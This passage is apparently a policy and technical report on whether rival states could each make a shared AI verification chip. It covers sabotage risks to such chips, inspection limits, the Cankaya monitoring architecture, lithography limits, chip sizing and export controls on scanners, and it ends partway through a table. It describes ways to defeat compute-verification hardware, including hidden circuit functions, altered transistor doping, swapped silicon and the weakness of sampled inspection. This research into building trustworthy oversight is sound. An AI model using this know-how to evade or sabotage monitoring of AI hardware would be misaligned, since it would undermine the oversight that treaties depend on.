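# Export controls on mature-node chipmaking and whether rival states can each fabricate a shared AI verification chip

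## Why each side would make its own verification chip, and what export controls reach

A verification chip is a small security processor that would help states check how other states use their artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. Nobody has yet built one for that purpose. Every party to an AI treaty would have to accept the chip's design, but a state has little reason to rely on a security device made in a rival's factory. Each side could therefore make its own. Chip factories, or fabs, depend on machines, software and materials from a handful of countries, and some of those countries apply export controls. These laws require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Whether those restrictions would stop a state from making a verification chip depends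 on which machines the chip needs and which rules apply to them.

The chip would help states verify agreements that they cannot check from a distance. A treaty might cap the computing power used to train a single AI model, or require certain tests before a company releases a model. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what its computers are calculating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to verify compliance. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). The paper adds that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

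One detailed hardware proposal, the "flexHEG" (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), combines a "guarantee processor" with a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). For stronger assurance, the paper favours a design in which the guarantee processor has direct access to the data going in and out of the AI chip, so nobody has to trust the AI chip's inner workings. Under a cap on training, the guarantee processor could count the AI chip's operations and sign the total with a secret key stored inside itself. An inspector abroad with the matching public key could then confirm which device produced the figure and that nobody had altered it since.

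All of this depends on one small chip. If its maker has kept a copy of the secret key or added a circuit that miscounts, the chip's signature can't be trusted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a separate guarantee processor is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure.

### The case for making it at home

In the literature on verification, the state that owns the data centre is called the prover and the state that checks it is called the verifier. The verifier worries that the chip will report compliance while the prover cheats. The prover worries that the chip will leak its AI models and trade secrets, or let a foreign government switch its hardware off. Neither state would therefore trust a chip made in the other's fab.

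Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, takes the hardest line on this. The working paper classes as "always untrusted" any processor that the party relying on it did not fabricate and assemble domestically, and inspection does not change the classification. (Cankaya's own system avoids a custom chip, but each side still has to rely on processors of its own making.)

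Even a small chip can be sabotaged in many ways, some of them very hard to detect. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the countermeasures from design through to manufacture and finds that none is sufficient on its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) highlights three of the attacks in that survey. A supplier can hide a malicious function in a circuit block that it licenses to the designers. A fab can change the chemical doping of a few transistors, which alters their behaviour without changing the layout. A packaging plant can swap one piece of silicon for another. No software update can repair any of these once the chip is in service. Governments also worry about foreign fabs. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards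 agency NIST, starts from the fact that most American-style "fabless" design companies depend on offshore factories.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three ways two hostile states could still end up with one system. In one, they could scrutinise an existing design, preferably open-source, until they trust it. In another, they could design a new chip together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a planted weakness harder to hide. The reason for going that far is that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of quietly weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

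Their remaining route is for states that cannot manage either of the others. Each of two blocs designs and manufactures its own chip to a common specification, and everything passes through both chips. The device compares their outputs and locks down if they differ. A backdoor in one chip then works only if the other chip has a matching one, and countries outside the two blocs can rely on the device as long as they believe the blocs are not colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement works best with only two blocs. It roughly doubles the cost of the security hardware, in their illustration from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The part that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

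They leave open how the two chips would be joined, including the important detail of what happens when the chips disagree. If any mismatch locks the device, either bloc can disable the other's AI hardware by shipping chips that give a wrong answer on command. The design protects against false reports much better than against sabotage, and a treaty would need a procedure for restarting locked machines.

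A verification chip with a shared design differs slightly from this scheme because the parties would agree on the circuit as well as the specification, but each bloc would still need a fab that can produce the chip. If every device contains one chip from each side, each fab has to supply the other bloc's data centres as well as its own.

The parties could avoid this duplication by sharing one fab, putting inspectors in it and examining what comes out. Aarne and Petrie describe such a regime, with cameras, resident staff from each bloc, machines that will print only the approved design, and independent testing. Inspectors would also closely image the chips in a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a saboteur slips *n* bad chips into the output, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 bad chips and about 1% for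 ten. Aarne and Petrie believe the layers together would make an attack extremely difficult, which may be right for attacks that need many chips. But they also point out that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device, and sampling gives almost no protection against that.

Imaging has a more basic limit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot prove that a finished leading-edge chip is what it should be without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. Laboratories can photograph a layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but this destroys the chip, and there is no known way to show that another chip from the same batch is identical. Harack and colleagues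 limit this finding to chips above a certain complexity and say that simple chips with much larger features can be imaged reliably. Their evidence for the claim about simple chips is thin (a published teardown of an Intel Pentium processor from the 1990s), and they call for research on where the practical limit lies.

A verification chip should be simple and have large features, so that a rival can take samples apart and compare them with the agreed design. Each side would still have reason to make its own, because the chips inspected this way are never the ones that go into service.

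### How a chip is made

Chipmaking starts with engineers writing code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this code into a list of logic gates, arranges the gates, routes the wires between them and produces a file of shapes for every layer of the chip. Most teams license ready-made circuits, called IP blocks, for parts such as the processor core or the memory. Teams also need the fab's process design kit (PDK), a set of files describing what that production line can make.

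A specialist shop then writes each layer's pattern onto a mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. Printing distorts fine patterns, so software slightly alters the shapes on the mask to compensate.

Inside the fab, machines build up the layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The first step is lithography, in which a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it. The relevant scanners use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). An immersion scanner is a 193 nm machine with water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer features. The next steps depend on the layer. Etching tools cut away material where the pattern leaves it exposed, implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and deposition tools lay down new films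 of metal or insulator. Inspection tools check for defects and misaligned layers along the way. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring, which can have more than 20 layers in complex chips.

Finally, the manufacturer tests the wafer, cuts it into separate chips and seals each in a package. A security chip also needs a secret signing key, a step that Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* places after fabrication. A party that fabricates its own silicon but sends it abroad for packaging is again exposed to the swapped-chip attack, so making a chip independently has to include these final steps too.

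A process node is a named generation of this procedure, such as 65 nm or 28 nm. Larger numbers refer to older generations, but they are not measurements. For example, Intel's "22 nm" process spaced its transistor gates 90 nm apart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*. Older nodes pack transistors less tightly, so the same circuit takes up more silicon and usually runs slower. Export-control policy usually calls 28 nm and everything older "mature" or "legacy". Outsiders also have some hope of checking chips made at these nodes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) finds that checks by imaging are reasonably achievable on chips from 90 nm to 28 nm, though they get harder as the features shrink.

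### Three grades of independent fabrication

Independent fabrication means that a party makes the chip in a fab it controls. That leaves open where the fab's machines came from and who keeps them running, and a state's position can differ greatly depending on the answer. Three grades are worth separating:

1. Serviced fabrication. The party owns the fab, the tools inside are foreign, and their vendors still supply spare parts, software and engineers.
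2. Cut-off fabrication. The party owns the fab and its foreign tools, but the vendors have stopped supporting them. The fab has to get by on stored parts, dismantled machines and its own repairs.
3. Domestic-tool fabrication. Every machine the process needs comes from the party's own toolmakers.

China shows why the grades need separate treatment. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, relies heavily on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous industry commentator @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates, without a published count, that Chinese fabs run about 350 advanced foreign lithography machines, and asks what happens to them if ASML, the Dutch company that built them, has to stop supplying parts and service. Chinese toolmakers are trying to build replacements. A country's fabs can therefore be independent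 in the first sense today, at risk of being moved to the second by a decision made abroad, and some years away from the third.

A scanner assembled in China may be only partly domestic. It could still contain foreign optics or lasers, which a supplier could withhold as easily as a finished machine. Very few firms can make the lenses for 193 nm machines. The Federation of American Scientists says the German firm Zeiss is the only one, but Nikon of Japan also makes lenses for its own scanners.

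The origin of a fab's tools matters less for trust than for supply. Cankaya's test depends on where the chip was fabricated and assembled, so a domestic fab full of Dutch and Japanese machines passes it. Aarne and Petrie treat compromised equipment as a possible attack, but the attacker would have to corrupt several machines without the fab's staff noticing and then get the altered chips past testing. A cautious state might still want its own engineers to watch every visit by a foreign technician. For most purposes, though, the grades differ in how long production can continue after a foreign government intervenes.

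### The kinds of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers US controls on chip technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is responsible for Dutch controls, with the minister for foreign trade deciding on licences, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry is responsible for Japan's. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the US government negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules on chipmaking equipment, but that differences in rules and licensing remain. A machine that one of the three countries blocks may be available from a company in another.

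The simplest export controls are list-based. A government publishes technical thresholds, as the United States does in its Commerce Control List, and any item that meets them needs a licence for export to the destinations named in the rule, whatever the buyer intends to do with it. Whether these controls restrict making a verification chip depends on whether the tools that can make it meet the thresholds.

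An end-use control restricts an item according to how it will be used. The same etching machine might need a licence for a line making advanced processors but not for one making 65 nm chips. Such a rule allows mature production, but it is hard to enforce because the seller has to find out what the buyer will do, and the buyer has reasons to be vague. BIS tells exporters which warning signs to look for, but their liability depends on what they knew, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a gap in the system.

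BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations to which specified exports need a licence that it usually refuses. These controls depend mainly on who the buyer is, so a listed fab can have trouble buying equipment even for old nodes. The list is also easy to avoid, because it covers only the companies, divisions and subsidiaries that it names. The Congressional Research Service reported that in September 2025 the large Chinese memory maker CXMT was still not on it and could buy American tools. Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020 to a group with ties to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to dealing with US suppliers. This evidence suggests that a state that wanted a verification chip could give the job to an unlisted fab, at least until BIS added that fab to the list.

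Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the United States claims control over goods made in other countries if their manufacture depended on US technology, software or equipment. BIS used the rule in 2020 to stop foreign fabs from making chips for Huawei, and in 2024 expanded it to cover chipmaking equipment. In principle, the rule can apply to a machine that has never been in the United States. In practice, its reach depends on the exemptions that BIS grants to allied countries with their own controls.

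A control can also apply to servicing, which includes the parts, software updates and engineers' visits that keep an installed machine working. Such a control turns serviced fabrication into cut-off fabrication without anyone removing a tool. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would restrict support for immersion equipment already in China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* still described the bill as a proposal in late November 2026.

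According to the Congressional Research Service, US export controls are intended to restrict China's ability to produce advanced chips and its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. It lists mature-node technology among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China. A Federation of American Scientists memo arguing for tougher policy goes further, claiming that US sanctions have done nothing to undermine Chinese production at 28 nm and above. That is an overstatement, because in 2024 BIS placed controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which fabs use for old and new generations of chips alike. A fab that intends to make only 65 nm chips may still need a machine that requires a licence, under a rule BIS wrote with much smaller nodes in mind.

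## Choosing the chip's node, size and production volume

The process node determines which machines a fab needs, and therefore which export controls matter. But treaty parties may not need a new chip. Cankaya argues that they could verify AI use with equipment mostly already on sale, and sets out a "reference architecture", a high-level design for others to criticise and build from.

### Whether a new chip is needed

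In this design, optical splitters copy the traffic on the cables entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A simple device called a network tap turns the copied traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. Computers belonging to the prover, the verifier and a third party each re-run the AI workload there and check whether it broke the rules, and no result leaves until their answers agree.

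Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The prover gets a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out, recalculates the hashes and checks whether the tap is leaking anything else. The only parts that both sides need to trust are simple analogue ones. The most basic optical splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

Cankaya gives two main reasons for avoiding a custom chip. The first is that the design is supposed to be deployable within weeks or months on AI hardware already installed, whereas new AI hardware with built-in monitoring would take years. The second is that it is hard to prove a chip works as claimed. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal custom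 chips.

The design still requires a domestic fab, because Cankaya's rule against foreign-made processors means that even "off-the-shelf" parts must be made domestically. A country that already makes suitable processors would save the time needed to design a new one, but a country with no fab would be no better off.

Some parts might also need custom hardware. Cankaya separates the powerful computers that re-run AI workloads from small, secure processors that give them instructions and check their answers. These processors may have to be custom field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic would probably need a purpose-made FPGA too, and nobody has yet built one. An FPGA uses many times more silicon than a fixed circuit doing the same job, so a state making its own FPGAs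 would have more reason to want a fine node than a state making a dedicated verification chip.

The architecture is a working draft with several unsolved problems. The parties would need a way to tell cheating from malfunction, and Cankaya suggests starting with inference (running a finished model) because verifying training is harder. A dedicated chip is therefore still worth considering, especially if it proves easy to make.

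### What each scanner can print

The fineness of a chip's wiring limits the choice of scanner. ASML gives the standard formula, known as the Rayleigh criterion, for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines, it reads:

half-pitch = *k*₁ × λ ÷ NA

The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when the lines and gaps are equally wide. The wavelength of the light is λ, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. A larger NA gives a sharper image but requires larger and more precise optics. ASML's *lenses and mirrors* describes optical systems more than 1.2 metres tall and weighing over a tonne.

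The remaining factor, *k*₁, covers everything else about the process, including the light-sensitive film, the angle of the light and the corrections to the mask. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. A *k*₁ of 0.35 is demanding but well within what fabs achieve in production. Closer to 0.25, small errors in focus or exposure ruin more of the pattern, and designers must follow strict rules about which shapes they can draw.

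The table below applies the formula to four kinds of light, using roughly the largest NA available for each. The 365 nm machines use ultraviolet light from mercury lamps and are older than DUV scanners.

| Light | NA | Half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.25 | Half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm | 0.65 | 140 nm | 197 nm |
| 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm | 93 nm |
| 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 52 nm | 73 nm |
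| 193 nm, immersion | 1.35 | 36 nm | 50 nm |

Water accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows. The NA of a lens in air cannot exceed 1, but water raises that limit because it bends light more strongly than air.

These figures need to be compared with the wiring of real chips, where the tightest wires are normally in or near the lowest metal layer. For TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, WikiChip lists pitches in that layer of 460 nm (*180 nm lithography process*), 340 nm (*130 nm lithography process*) and 240 nm (*90 nm lithography process*). Kahng writes in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality* that the half-pitch has historically shrunk by 30% with each node. Applied to the 90 nm node's pitch, this rule gives about 168 nm for the 65 nm node and 118 nm for the 40 nm node. Kahng also gives a minimum pitch of 64 nm for 20 nm foundries, which by the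 same rule implies about 91 nm for the 28 nm node, one step earlier.

For each node, the table below shows the least capable scanner that could print the tightest wires in one exposure, the *k*₁ it would need, and the *k*₁ the next scanner down would need.

| Node | Metal pitch | Half-pitch | Least capable scanner | *k*₁ needed | *k*₁ for the next scanner down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 460 nm | 230 nm | 365 nm | 0.41 | – |
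| 130 nm | 340 nm | 170 nm | 248 nm | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 90 nm | 240 nm | 120 nm | 248 nm | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 65 nm | 168 nm (estimate) | 84 nm | 193 nm, dry | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 40 nm | 118 nm (estimate) | 59 nm | 193 nm, immersion | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 28 nm | 91 nm (estimate) | 46 nm | 193 nm, immersion | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The formula rules out printing 28 nm wiring with a dry scanner in one exposure, because the required *k*₁ is below 0.25. It does not strictly rule out a dry scanner at 40 nm or a 248 nm scanner at 65 nm. The 248 nm scanner would need about the same *k*₁ at 65 nm as an immersion scanner needs at 28 nm, which fabs have managed for years. A state with no better scanner might try it. But the formula describes evenly spaced lines, and a working chip also needs contact holes and irregular shapes that are harder to print. Manufacturers have generally left more margin than the table does,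 using 248 nm light at 180 nm and dry 193 nm light for the finest layers at 90 nm.

Evidence from real fabs fits the calculation fairly well. TSMC adopted immersion lithography for its 40 nm process, which went into volume production in 2008. In 2005, it had said only that its 65 nm process "may be" the first to use immersion, which is consistent with dry scanners still being good enough at that node. TechInsights, which takes chips apart and analyses them, notes that the 20 nm node needed finer features than a single exposure could resolve. By the formula, a 64 nm pitch would need a *k*₁ of 0.22 even with immersion.

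Intel's 45 nm generation seems to be an exception because Intel made it with dry 193 nm scanners, but its tightest wires had a pitch of 160 nm, which is closer to the table's figure for 65 nm than for 40 nm. A state could likewise call its process "45 nm" without owning an immersion scanner, so the pitch is a better guide than the name to whether a process needs one.

Fabs can also get around the single-exposure limit by printing half the lines and then printing the other half in the gaps. This method, called double patterning, takes extra scanner time and etching, and the two patterns have to line up within a few nanometres. It makes sense for a valuable processor that has to be small and fast, but a verification chip can use wider wires instead.

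For a state without immersion scanners, 65 nm is the finest node that looks straightforward to fabricate. It is also coarse enough for a rival to check sample chips by imaging. The export rules for scanners use a version of the same resolution formula, so the boundary between 65 nm and 40 nm matters legally as well as technically.

### An example chip

The verification chip signs reports about AI hardware, so it needs a processor core, cryptographic engines, memory and secure storage for its signing key. Earl Grey, a security chip from the open-source project OpenTitan, has all of these and has already been manufactured. It was designed to check that a computer's software is genuine, which requires much the same parts.

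Engineers measure circuit size in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate, a simple logic gate. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists the size of every block in the design. The table groups these blocks by function and gives rounded sizes.

| Part of the chip | Thousand gate equivalents |
|---|---|
| Processor core | 264 |
| Engine for public-key cryptography | 368 |
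| Engines for hashing and encryption | 532 |
| Main working memory | 743 |
| Read-only memory for start-up code | 65 |
| Permanent key storage and key management | 490 |
| Random-number generation | 260 |
| Connections to the outside (pads) | 551 |
| Everything else (interfaces, clocks, alarms) | 836 |
| Total | 4,108 |

A second source, *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025), supports the total. It reports that a memory-protection feature adds 24,000 gate equivalents to the processor core, and estimates that this is 0.6% of the whole Earl Grey chip. That implies a chip of about 4 million gate equivalents.

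The total leaves out the flash memory, which holds the chip's software when the power is off. OpenTitan specifies one mebibyte of flash, in two banks of 512 kibibytes. Flash needs extra manufacturing steps that many fabs don't offer. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, faced this problem when they prepared a version of Earl Grey for a 22 nm process. They replaced the flash with static memory (SRAM), which loses its contents without power, and had the chip reload its encrypted software from a separate flash chip each time it started. They also cut the main storage from megabytes to 64 kilobytes to save space.

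A verification chip could copy this trick, but not everything else that Ciani and colleagues did. They also replaced the one-time-programmable fuses, which normally hold secret keys, with read-only memory. The mask fixes the contents of that memory, so every chip would have the same keys. This is fine for a research prototype, but a verifier has to know which device signed a report, and anyone who extracted the key from one chip could forge reports from all of them. A real verification chip would need fuses or some other memory that the fab can write separately in each chip. The prototype also lacks Earl Grey's tamper sensors and physical random number source.

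Storage tends to get harder at finer nodes. OpenTitan is replacing the flash and fuses in its second-generation chip with resistive memory to support newer manufacturing processes. In *Looking ahead*, OpenTitan expects this memory to be functionally complete in the last quarter of 2026 and mature in 2027. A state building an older-node chip can keep using the established flash and fuses.

The chip's area at each node can be estimated from its gate count. A typical NAND gate occupies about 5.1 square micrometres (µm²) at 130 nm, 1.44 µm² at 65 nm and 0.5 µm² at 28 nm. A layout also needs gaps for wiring, so the estimate assumes that circuits fill 70% of the chip. At 65 nm this gives 4.108 million gates × 1.44 µm² ÷ 0.7, or about 8.5 mm².

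Replacing a full mebibyte of flash with SRAM adds roughly 10 million memory cells, including those for error correction. Each cell takes up 2.14 µm² in TSMC's 130 nm process, according to WikiChip, and 0.57 µm² in the 65 nm process that Intel announced. The smallest cell in *A Highly Manufacturable 28nm CMOS Low Power Platform Technology* is 0.127 µm². With the same allowance for space between circuits, the totals are:

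| Node | Earl Grey's circuits | SRAM replacing the flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 30 mm² | 30 mm² | 60 mm² |
| 65 nm | 8.5 mm² | 8 mm² | 17 mm² |
| 28 nm | 3 mm² | 2 mm² | 5 mm² |

These estimates are rough. The gate-equivalent count for memories and pads depends on the process OpenTitan used to calculate it, and pads hardly shrink from one node to the next. Published density claims also vary. New Electronics' *TSMC launches 40nm process* reported that 40 nm has more than twice the gate density of 65 nm, and the 28 nm paper claims 2.3 times the density of 45 nm. Together, these figures suggest that logic should shrink by a factor of more than four between 65 nm and 28 nm. Kahng found that density in real products had risen by only about 1.6 times per node since 2007, or 2.6 times over two nodes. The gate sizes used here shrink by a factor of 2.9.

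The layout by Ciani and colleagues suggests that the estimates are, if anything, too large. Their whole security block took up 1.7 mm² at 22 nm, and about 35% of that was a reduced stand-in for flash. The other circuits took up about 1.1 mm², compared with the estimate of 3 mm² at 28 nm. Part of the difference is because the 22 nm process is denser and the layout left out the pads, fuses and sensors.

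The example from here on is a 65 nm chip measuring 5 mm by 5 mm (25 mm²). It is about 50% larger than the estimated 17 mm², leaving room for tamper sensors, extra memory and a layout that is easy to inspect. At 130 nm, the same functions would need a much larger chip, but it could still be manufactured.

Speed could be a better reason than size to choose a finer node. The hashing engine that Ciani and colleagues tested takes at least 80 clock cycles to hash 64 bytes, so at the 500 MHz they aimed for at 22 nm, it could hash at most 3.2 gigabits per second. A fast data-centre link carries 400 gigabits per second. Hashing all of its traffic would take at least 125 such engines, which together would have more than twice as many gates as Earl Grey. Engines designed for speed would use the silicon more efficiently, but clocks also run slower at 65 nm. The example chip can protect keys, count operations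 and sign reports. If a treaty also required it to read everything entering and leaving an AI chip, the parties would have a good reason to prefer 28 nm.

### How many wafers the chip needs

No treaty sets how many chips the parties would need, so 10 million is an assumption. Cankaya uses a fleet of 200,000 AI chips as an example. If each AI chip had one verification chip from each side, 10 million from each side would cover 50 fleets of that size. Cankaya suggests that one monitored group could contain a few hundred AI chips, so network-level monitoring would need far fewer verification chips.

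Fabs make chips of this kind on wafers 300 mm across. The usual approximation for the number of whole chips that fit on a wafer is:

chips per wafer = π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the chip's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For the example chip, this comes to 2,827 − 133, or about 2,690. The narrow lanes where a saw cuts the chips apart would reduce this by a few per cent.

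If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of chips with none is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area. A density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre is a sensible assumption for a state working with whatever tools it has, though it would be poor for an established process. With a chip area of 0.25 cm², the yield is 88%, or about 2,380 good chips per wafer. Ten million good chips would then take about 4,200 wafers.

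The next table repeats the calculation for the smaller estimates above, assuming a 130 nm process on 200 mm wafers, the wafer size WikiChip lists for that generation.

| Version of the chip | Area | Wafer diameter | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm, minimum | 60 mm² | 200 mm | 345 | 29,000 |
| 65 nm, minimum | 17 mm² | 300 mm | 3,670 | 2,700 |
| 65 nm, example chip | 25 mm² | 300 mm | 2,380 | 4,200 |
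| 28 nm, minimum | 5 mm² | 300 mm | 13,500 | 740 |

A mid-sized mature fab can process around 40,000 wafers a month, so the example order would use about a tenth of a month's output, or three days of production. Each wafer would still take two or three months to pass through the line. Spread over a year, the order would be 350 wafers a month, which is less than 1% of the fab's capacity and small enough for a pilot line. Even the 130 nm version would need less than a month's output from a fab that processed 40,000 of the smaller wafers a month.

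This conclusion holds even if the assumptions contain large errors. The yield would have to fall from 88% to about 9% before the order for the example chip filled a 300 mm fab for a whole month. Destroying one chip in every thousand for inspection would add only four or five wafers to the order.

Scanners have plenty of spare capacity too. A 65 nm chip might need 35 exposures per wafer, so 4,200 wafers would need about 147,000. At a modest 100 wafers an hour, one dry 193 nm scanner could finish them in 61 days running continuously, or about four months running half the time. It would actually have less to do, since only the finest layers need 193 nm light and older machines can print the rest.

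A limit on the number of tools a country can buy would therefore do little to stop it from making verification chips. Such limits can restrict the production of AI chips, which are large and need many more steps on scarcer machines. But a state that already has a 65 nm fab could set aside a few days of production for the example chip with little effect on the fab's other customers. To prevent production, controls would have to leave the state without any working machine for at least one essential step. A line with one machine of each type could make enough chips, but it would stop whenever a machine broke down and nobody could repair it.

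## Lithography scanners and the line between 65 nm and 40 nm

Lithography is the step where export controls come closest to leaving a state without a working machine. Outside China, three companies make nearly all the scanners that fabs use: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. The US, Dutch and Japanese governments all restrict sales of the best immersion scanners but treat dry ones much more leniently, so the rules matter far more for a verification chip at 40 nm or 28 nm than for one at 65 nm.

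### Testing a scanner against the US rule

The current US test comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued in October 2023 and amended in December 2024. An exporter can apply most of the test using a machine's data sheet.

The exporter first checks the scanner's wavelength, because any scanner that uses light shorter than 193 nm is on the control list whatever its other features. In practice, these are extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light to print the finest layers of advanced chips, and no verification chip would need one.

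If the wavelength is 193 nm or longer, the exporter calculates the machine's resolution with the half-pitch formula. BIS fixes *k*₁ at 0.25, so the result doesn't depend on the buyer's skill. The strictest controls apply only if the result is 45 nm or less. The best immersion scanners qualify at 36 nm, but dry 193 nm scanners (52 nm) and 248 nm scanners (67 nm) do not. Better lenses could not get a dry 193 nm scanner to 45 nm, because that takes an NA of about 1.07 and the limit in air is 1.

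The 45 nm threshold is a line width that no fab achieves in production, not a process node. At a more practical *k*₁ of 0.35, a machine exactly on the threshold would print lines 63 nm wide. The tightest wires are about 84 nm wide at the 65 nm node and 59 nm wide at the 40 nm node, so the threshold falls between the two nodes.

The value of *k*₁ matters as much as the threshold. The earlier version of this control also used a 45 nm threshold, but with a *k*₁ of 0.35, which put the best immersion scanners at 50 nm and left them off the list. BIS added them by lowering *k*₁ to 0.25 and keeping the 45 nm threshold.

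The last technical test is overlay, which measures how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. BIS uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the error when the same machine prints both patterns. In 2023 it listed immersion scanners in two bands, one for errors of 1.50 nm or less and one for errors above that, up to 2.40 nm. Neither band covered machines with larger errors.

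Double patterning, which fabs use to make advanced chips on immersion scanners, requires good overlay. Chips printed in single exposures can tolerate much larger alignment errors. As a rule of thumb, the total error can be about a fifth of the half-pitch, which is 9 nm at the 28 nm node and 17 nm at 65 nm. The scanner causes only part of that error, but a machine well outside the 2.40 nm limit could still print a 28 nm verification chip. ASML's NXT:1950i, an immersion scanner from 2009, has an overlay of about 2.5 nm, so it falls just outside the control.

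In December 2024, BIS moved the less precise band to a new part of the list. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), BIS believed these scanners had legitimate uses in mature production and did not warrant a licence requirement for a whole country. The table shows where each type of scanner now falls.

| Scanner | Resolution under the rule | Overlay error | US list entry |
|---|---|---|---|
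| 248 nm, NA 0.93 | 67 nm | Any | 3B991 |
| 193 nm dry, NA 0.93 | 52 nm | Any | 3B991 |
| 193 nm immersion, NA 1.35 | 36 nm | Above 2.40 nm | 3B991 |
| 193 nm immersion, NA 1.35 | 36 nm | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 3B993 |
| 193 nm immersion, NA 1.35 | 36 nm | 1.50 nm or less | 3B001 |

A scanner in 3B001 needs a licence for China, Macau and the other countries that BIS treats as subject to arms embargoes, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. A scanner in 3B993 needs one only for certain buyers and uses. Equipment in 3B991 generally needs no licence for China, although a dry scanner can need one if the buyer is on the Entity List or makes advanced chips at the same facility.

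An export that needs a licence may still be approved. Under the 2023 rule, BIS normally refuses applications to supply Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means 16/14 nm and below, or any chip with non-planar transistors. BIS considers applications case by case if the fab makes only older chips and no other end-use or buyer restriction applies. A 28 nm fab could therefore apply for even the most precise immersion scanner and might get it. But under the 2024 rule, exporters should treat such an order as a warning sign, because a fab that wants equipment designed for advanced chips may be planning to make them.

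### When US rules reach a foreign machine

ASML, Nikon and Canon build their scanners abroad, so BIS needs a legal basis for controlling them. One basis is the American parts inside. Under the de minimis test, US law normally covers a foreign machine bound for China only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. Below that threshold, the exporter needs no US licence on this basis.

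In 2023, BIS removed the minimum amount of controlled American content needed for its rules to cover scanners in the 1.50 to 2.40 nm band, but only if the buyer would use them to develop or produce advanced chips. The change did not cover a Dutch scanner going to a fab that made only 28 nm chips. BIS also waived this rule when the exporting country had put the same machine on its own control list, which gave the Netherlands a reason to list it.

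The second basis is the foreign direct product rule, which BIS extended in 2024 to scanners in 3B001, the most precise immersion machines. The rule now covers a foreign-made scanner if it contains a chip from a plant that depends on specified American technology. BIS considers such plants so common that it tells exporters to assume the rule may apply to any machine that contains a chip.

This formally covers every modern scanner, but exporters in the Netherlands and Japan are exempt from the licence requirement unless they have a parent company in China or another country in the embargoed group. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments already controlled most of the equipment the new rule covers. For a scanner shipped directly by its manufacturer, the licence that matters is usually the Dutch or Japanese one.

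### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Dutch government has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019. It added immersion scanners in two stages, beginning with the newest models.

| Date | Dutch step | ASML models |
|---|---|---|
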